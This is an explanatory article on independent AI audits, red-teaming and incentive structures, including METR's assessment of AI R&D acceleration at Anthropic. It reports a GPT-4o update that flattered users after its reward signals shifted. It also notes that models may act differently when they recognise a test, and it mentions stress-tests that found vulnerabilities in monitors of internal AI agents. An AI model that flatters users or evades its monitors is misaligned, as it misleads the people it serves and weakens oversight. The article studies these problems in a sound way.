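# Independent audits of AI incentive structures and continuous red-teaming: how they work and where they fall short

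## What audits, red-teaming and incentive structures mean

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, a company practice or a company's claim against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find its weaknesses before other people do. Companies that build large AI models use both methods, which governments increasingly expect. An audit can also examine incentives, meaning the rewards that push a model, a product or a whole company towards some behaviours and away from others.

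*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. If a law demands "red-teaming" or "an audit" without saying what for, the resulting work may serve a different purpose from the one lawmakers intended.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company says its chatbot does not flatter users. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency of AI models to flatter people or agree with them too readily. There are several ways to investigate the company's claim.

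The most direct method is an evaluation, a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or tends to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) evaluated 11 widely used models. They gave the models thousands of requests for personal advice and, among the answers that took an explicit position, measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done. On general advice questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and in 51% of those cases the models said the poster was not in the wrong. A company could run the same test on its own chatbot, but the result would apply only to these prompts and this definition of flattery. The human baseline also came from Reddit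 voters and advice columnists, who, as the researchers note, probably reflect American norms.

Red-teamers would search for situations in which the chatbot fails, perhaps a long conversation or a user in distress, rather than stick to a fixed list of questions. A single success proves that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Bogen points out that the term "red-teaming" covers two quite different aims. Discovering harms that nobody foresaw requires a broad mix of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways. Checking whether a particular safeguard works may need specialists and a precise protocol. Continuous red-teaming repeats the exercise throughout development and deployment, using each finding to guide fixes and retests.

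An auditor would probably begin by having the company specify which version of the chatbot the claim covers and how much agreement counts as flattery. The auditor could then read the company's test results, rerun some of the tests, confirm that the tested version is the one the public uses, and ask staff whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Evaluations, red-team findings, emails, board minutes and interviews are all evidence for an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal by more than forty researchers for regular audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It distinguishes verifying a company's claims from judging its systems and practices against outside standards. The proposal includes the second task because a company can always make its claims trivial, for example by saying only that it thought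 about flattery before release, which would be easy to verify but of little value.

Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives its readers. Two auditors might both report that the chatbot does not flatter, one after reading a summary that the company wrote and the other after testing the live product and questioning the engineers. The second report deserves more trust. To make such differences clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception on anything important. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

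### Who does the checking

A developer's own staff are well placed to test a model because they know how it works, can see everything, and can start months before release, when changes are easier to make. But they answer to the managers whose product they are judging. Many large organisations deal with this problem through internal audit, a unit that checks other units and reports to the board instead of to their managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes such units as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions.

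Outsiders hired by the company work under a contract that gives them access but can also limit what they examine, what they publish and when. Outsiders with no contract, such as Cheng and colleagues at their universities, can study what they like and report what they find, but they usually have only the public product. They cannot see how the company trained it or what its own tests found.

More independent auditors tend to have less access. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen says that people with no relationship to a company may be unable even to confirm that the data it gives them are accurate. Employment status alone is a poor guide to independence. Bogen puts an internal audit team and a contractor who works under publication limits in the same middle band of independence, because independence depends on who controls the scope, the questions and the disclosure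 of findings. Some newer arrangements try to avoid the trade-off between independence and access, for instance by placing outside evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's.

### Three layers of incentives

An incentive structure is the set of rewards acting on a model, a product or a company, and the behaviour those rewards encourage. Flattery is a good example of how incentives at these three levels fit together, because it has already caused a public failure. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and then published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

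The innermost layer is the reward signal, the score that developers use in training to make some behaviour more likely. In the training stage that OpenAI describes, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Developers use several signals at once (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and their relative weights shape the result. An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for good judgment and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on judgment and 0.1 on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody asked for flattery.

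Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the thumbs data likely contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

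The next layer is the product, which includes the metrics a company uses to judge a release and the revenue that depends on people coming back. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. They seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

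Cheng and colleagues give a reason to expect the same mistake elsewhere. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, people either read an AI model's verdict on a quarrel or discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28% in the reading experiment and 10% in the live conversations. The experiments measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did, and did not measure revenue. Still, a team that tunes its product to ratings and repeat use would be moving towards the version that served people worse while its metrics improved.

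Economists and engineers call this pattern Goodhart's law. Once a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure instead of what it was meant to represent.

The outermost layer acts on the company and the people in it, through pay, deadlines and competition. An executive whose bonus depends on user retention has a reason not to fix a flattering chatbot, which is presumably why Georgetown Law (2025) recommended that executive pay should not reward "sycophantic design choices that boost retention at the expense of safety". Brundage and colleagues describe how deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that stops to investigate is delayed while its rivals keep shipping. Each person can respond reasonably to their own incentives, and together they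 can still produce a harmful product that none of them wanted.

The layers also affect one another. A company under pressure to grow picks engagement metrics, and user feedback from the product can then become a reward signal in the next round of training. An auditor who tests only the finished model will catch some of the resulting problems, but will have little idea what caused them or whether the next update will bring them back.

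### The case for outside checks, and the case against relying on them

A developer that checks itself chooses what to test and which results to publish. In April 2025, OpenAI had automated evaluations, safety tests, expert testers and a user trial, but it had not listed flattery among the things to measure before a launch. Outsiders can bring different expertise and are less prone to the groupthink of a close team. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

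A company's choice of what to publish is harder for outsiders to correct. People who read only its public reports can hardly tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result, but an auditor with access to internal records might find out. Auditors who work with several companies can also compare them and recommend one company's good safeguards to another.

An outside auditor might have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, but only with the right criteria. Brundage and colleagues put emotional dependence on AI and AI-induced psychosis in a category of social risks, where the dangers of flattery most naturally belong. By their reading, the recent California and New York laws on frontier AI leave that category out, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have had no particular reason to look for flattery.

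Outsiders also know less than the people who built the system, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on outside checks. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their assessments were one-off, though companies kept changing the products.

Audits also take time and money. *Required Evaluations* (2024) describes responses to a request for views on AI accountability from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another respondent called the costs modest compared with those of developing the system. Both could be right, since a fee that would strain a small firm is minor for a company that trains frontier models. For the larger company, a delayed release may well matter more than the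 fee.

A useful audit may also require access to training methods, customer data or details of safeguards that an attacker would want, and every additional person who sees them increases the risk of a leak. NTIA lists a proposal under which auditors could run only specific queries on a company's data and would never hold the data themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms. Both approaches reduce the risk of a leak, but they also leave fewer people able to check the auditor's reasoning.

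The most serious objection to audits is probably that they can create false confidence. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, though the auditor promised something much narrower. AI audits can be misread in the same way. A 2021 New York City law requires independent audits of automated hiring tools for a specific form of bias. Bogen considers these audits good for comparing employers but poorly suited to finding new kinds of discrimination. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That outcome is more likely when an auditor depends on the company's fees.

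### From testing pledges to audit commitments

Officials have nonetheless steadily come to expect more outside checks. In July 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that their systems would be tested before release, partly by outsiders, but the pledge did not require an audit. By March 2024 NTIA was arguing for mandatory independent evaluations where the risks warranted them, while business groups thought any such requirement premature. In December 2025 about 40 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Their requests, summarised in Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), included safety tests, named responsible executives and independent third-party audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 and have since agreed to hire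 an external auditor by 31 December. The commitment is still voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

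## How an external audit is carried out

The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will have no standard procedure to follow. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier developers usually show outsiders non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Most engagements still follow roughly the same order. The two sides agree on a scope, the auditor gets access, collects evidence and reaches a conclusion, the company asks for redactions, and someone publishes a report. The company usually has some say at most of these steps.

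The most detailed recent example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In the late summer and autumn of 2026, its staff investigated whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The question matters because a company whose models help build their successors might move faster than its own safety work, and much faster than outsiders can follow. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, together with a shorter review of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

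### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditor and the company negotiate the scope, but the company has more leverage because it can refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and to be free to adjust the scope if they find something unexpected. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor.

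If the scope is too narrow, the auditor's findings can be correct but leave out important risks. For example, an auditor might find that a chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. Thieves might still steal the model, or staff might be running an internal version that never refuses. Concluding from the chatbot's refusals that the company has the risk of cyberattacks under control would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

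Finding criteria to audit against is harder, because AI has little that compares to the accounting standards financial auditors use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that what companies say about the danger of losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, outsiders should spend less effort checking claims and more investigating open questions, as scientists do, because the evidence needed to set standards does not exist yet.

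METR used both approaches at Anthropic. For the companion review, it judged whether an argument Anthropic had written held up, which is close to an audit in the strict sense. For the main assessment, it investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. An open question like this gives investigators more freedom, but more depends on their judgment because there is no set standard to pass.

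The audit's scope also shrank. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The split would have been unusually good evidence of the company's priorities, because computing power is expensive and whatever is used for one purpose is unavailable for the other. Readers know about the missing check only because METR disclosed it.

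### What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

Once the scope is settled, what an auditor can find out depends mostly on what the company opens up.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released system treats ordinary users | Unreleased versions, training methods, the company's own test results |
| Query access to chosen versions, sometimes before release or with safeguards switched off | How often a particular version fails a particular test | Why it fails, and whether prompts that nobody tried would cause worse failures |
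| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and training data | How the model processes a request, what it can do after further training, whether test questions appeared in its training data | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal documents | What the company knew, when it knew it, and whether its public claims match its records | Whether the records are complete and staff follow the written rules |
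| Staff | How decisions came about, and what an ambiguous figure means | Whether people remember correctly and speak freely |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot look inside the model, so a clean result shows only that the auditor's prompts did not trigger a failure.

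"White-box" access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity. The auditor can then calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use that to search for failures systematically. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that safety training had suppressed but not removed. Researchers later tested the value of deeper access by asking teams to find an objective hidden in a model.

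The paper's third category, "outside-the-box" access, covers code, documentation, data and internal evaluation results. Auditors can use these to examine how the company built the system and to aim tests at its likely weak points. Sharing this material could lead to leaks, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose to address with technical, physical and legal safeguards. They also conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly.

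Even full access can come too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, the version a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo's example is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so checking the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is an evaluator that has been taking steps to work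 inside companies, but its point about timing seems right.

METR described its access at Anthropic as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The access covered metrics from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). For the most advanced systems, METR therefore had access to documents and staff but lacked the basic query access in the second row of the table, and it could not rerun the tests behind the scores it was given.

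### Gathering the evidence

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held around fifteen interviews. The team was small for a company of Anthropic's size and had to choose what to pursue.

Some of the most useful evidence was mundane. Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, including models it never released. Public launches alone give a delayed and incomplete picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Including them raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, up from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

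Interviews helped explain the numbers. By Brinsa's account, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because setting up a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI help they now test many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and even a researcher who does set up experiments 12 times faster may then wait a week for a training run to finish.

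Auditors also need to check written evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the company's models. METR did not need access to a model to assess the survey. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

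An auditor can also test the company's defences directly. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor working from a written description of the system would probably not have found them.

### Reaching a conclusion

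METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions at Anthropic. Its main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

The method compares how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. METR's main estimate was that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a hypothetical case where the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would since have risen by 19 a year. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

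The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as acceleration. When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

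The benchmark was inconclusive, so METR did not rely on it alone. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clearly defined goal and a result that can be graded.

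Working out the cause was harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this was an informed guess rather than a measurement. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

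The companion review dealt with a more conventional audit question, whether Anthropic had described its own risks correctly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning threshold well short of the danger it is worried about, so that it has time to prepare.

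METR could form this view partly because it had read a private version of the report. In the public version, as Benzinga (2026) reported, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that it had become less confident of this. The private version, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the number was. (Anthropic's factor compares research with and without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compares two periods,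 so the two figures are not interchangeable.)

Cotra went further than the official review, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. This policy sets out what Anthropic will do as its models become more capable.

An auditor can also accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would hide. In the May review, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. But Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and METR said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

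Companies usually see a draft before publication, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes and to soften criticism. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. METR handled this in May by publishing two reviews of the risk report, one of the version it first received and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. It told readers to refer to the first, where they can see what the company got wrong before an outsider pointed it out.

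### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would withstand attempts at deception.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a system for a limited period and draws conclusions mainly about that system's properties. If the company gave a misleading account of how it trained or deployed the model, the auditor might well not notice. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

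At AAL-2, the auditor must have more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. This level also extends the audit from a system to the company, including how it protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor can check one source against another, but a company determined to deceive could probably still mislead the auditor.

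At AAL-3, the auditor would assume even less about the company's systems, processes and risks. It would still have to trust the company to some extent, since only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception on anything that matters. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would need to confirm that the records are genuine and that the company is not hiding a model or a training run. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose research and pilot audits, first at AAL-3 and later at AAL-4, to find out what each level would require.

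METR's assessment had some features of AAL-2, notably the interviews and the data on training compute. But METR used figures supplied by Anthropic and had to assume they were accurate and reasonably complete. It also looked at one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's risks much more broadly.

### Redacting and publishing

The assurance levels describe what an auditor has to accept without verification, but readers of the published report may have to accept much more, depending on what the company removes from it.

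Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

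METR put a notice about this at the top of the assessment. Further down, a table listed the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The material it had to withhold included key intermediate measures, forecasts, details of bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power). Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information, but METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

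This kind of disclosure shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgment, although they still cannot see the evidence. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who could see it might interpret it differently.

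Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. This argument deserves some weight, because publishing details that help rivals go faster could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the same redactions serve both public safety and Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted.

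Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mostly through public documents, which tend to be too vague to copy. Outside scientists cannot contribute much to standards if they know far less than the companies. Published evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators, because a verdict without evidence looks much the same whether the investigator was careful or friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The November assessment fell well short of this, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than it would have liked.

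More people can read an audit report without all of it being published. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report. He suggests that Congress demand the complete text.

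Redactions have not always been so severe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions, and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, publicly listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions.

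Other arrangements were less open to scrutiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, part of the May review, notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says that four companies let METR test their internal models for a joint report on AI agents that might deliberately cause harm, and that each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in it.

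METR also disclosed its own ties to Anthropic. It took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even when it is unpaid.

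Publication also takes time. The companion review appeared on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier, which is a long time at the pace METR estimated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when those no longer hold. They would occasionally audit slow-moving matters, such as governance, in depth, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and add reviews after a serious incident or a major release.

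### Putting evaluators inside the company

One way to shorten the delay is to have evaluators already embedded in the company. On 12 September 2026, a month after METR had started its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The first step in his three-step plan was to embed evaluators, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. The other two were for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

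Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. They could check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

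METR's turn came on 15 October, two weeks before it finished the assessment. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It argues that they need expertise in how tests can go wrong, and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company.

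The six members of the METR team have desks in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could therefore remove the reasons for a conclusion it cannot block. The new redaction right sounds narrower than the one Anthropic had over the November assessment, which covered any non-public information, but how much narrower will depend on who decides what counts as sensitive.

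Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so two companies could both advertise embedded evaluators and mean very different things by the term. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel to his earlier essay, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

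OpenAI has also given outsiders access, though the example METR has published lasted only three weeks. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal agents. In October 2026 they reported finding several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

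## Internal audit inside AI companies

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic learning things that many of the staff already knew. Internal auditors avoid much of that delay because they work for the company, but they need enough independence to criticise their employer.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) reserves "internal audit" for the unit that evaluates how a company manages risk and that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. People often use the term more broadly, for any check that a company's staff carry out.

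A safety team might design a model's safeguards, test for dangerous abilities and advise on whether to release the model. An internal auditor would instead check whether the team ran the tests it had promised and whether managers considered the results. The auditor must have had no part in the team's work, but need not be a better safety researcher than its members.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, describes this division of work as "three lines". The first line is the people whose work creates the risk and who manage it day to day. The second line sets limits, monitors the first line and challenges its decisions. Internal audit is the third line, which checks both and tells the board what it finds.

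At a frontier developer, the first line would include the researchers who train a model, the engineers who run it and the product managers who release it. The second would include risk officers and compliance staff. Suppose the company requires stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help with cyberattacks. The research team tests a new model, and a risk officer reviews the results and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Auditors check that the tests were thorough enough to reveal what the model could do, that the officer saw all the results, and that any required safeguards were in place before release.

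Safety teams do not fit neatly into this scheme. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is in the first line, while a colleague who tests those refusals is closer to the second. In a small company, one person may do both jobs. The labels are useful mainly for spotting cases where people are checking their own decisions.

### An early procedure

Much of the thinking about internal AI audits goes back to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. They wanted companies to audit a system while they were still building it, because outside audits tended to come after a product had already harmed people. Their procedure has five stages, and each one leaves documents that a later reader can check:

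1. **Scoping.** Auditors review what the system is for, which principles the company has promised to follow, and whom the system could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is building what, interview those people, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the records of the model and its training data. If a record is missing, they may make the product team write it.
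4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on fixes with the engineers, and write a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate their audit with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It might fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, so the audit could lead the company to use more varied training data and make the automatic trigger optional. The other product screens families for child abuse. A missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company might cancel the project.

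This was a proposal with hypothetical examples, not a trial. The proposed audit measures a product against the company's own principles, so it will not be very demanding if those principles are vague. One of the examples, a photo booth, has a single purpose, but a frontier model has more uses than anyone could list at the scoping stage. Raji and colleagues deliberately left open how a company should choose which systems to audit, and that choice may be the hardest part for a frontier developer.

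### Choosing what to audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Gomez and colleagues published in December 2025, begins with how to choose what to audit. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, ranks the company's risks by likelihood and impact, then traces how each risk could lead to harm and which controls are supposed to prevent it. The executive then proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. A sample plan allots 100 days to checking the company's tests for cyberattack abilities, 100 to the classifiers that block dangerous outputs, and 80 to its incident response.

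Gomez and colleagues sort such audits into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | What this level alone cannot establish | How soon findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, refusals, classifiers | Whether someone could steal the model | Quickly, as models and attacks change |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, protection of model weights, incident response | How often attacks on the model succeed, or whether releasing it was wise | More slowly |
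| Governance | Board oversight, who can approve or override a decision, the accuracy of public statements | Whether the technical safeguards work | Slowest |

Model-level audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they are also the easiest to pass without managing risks well in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched the known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

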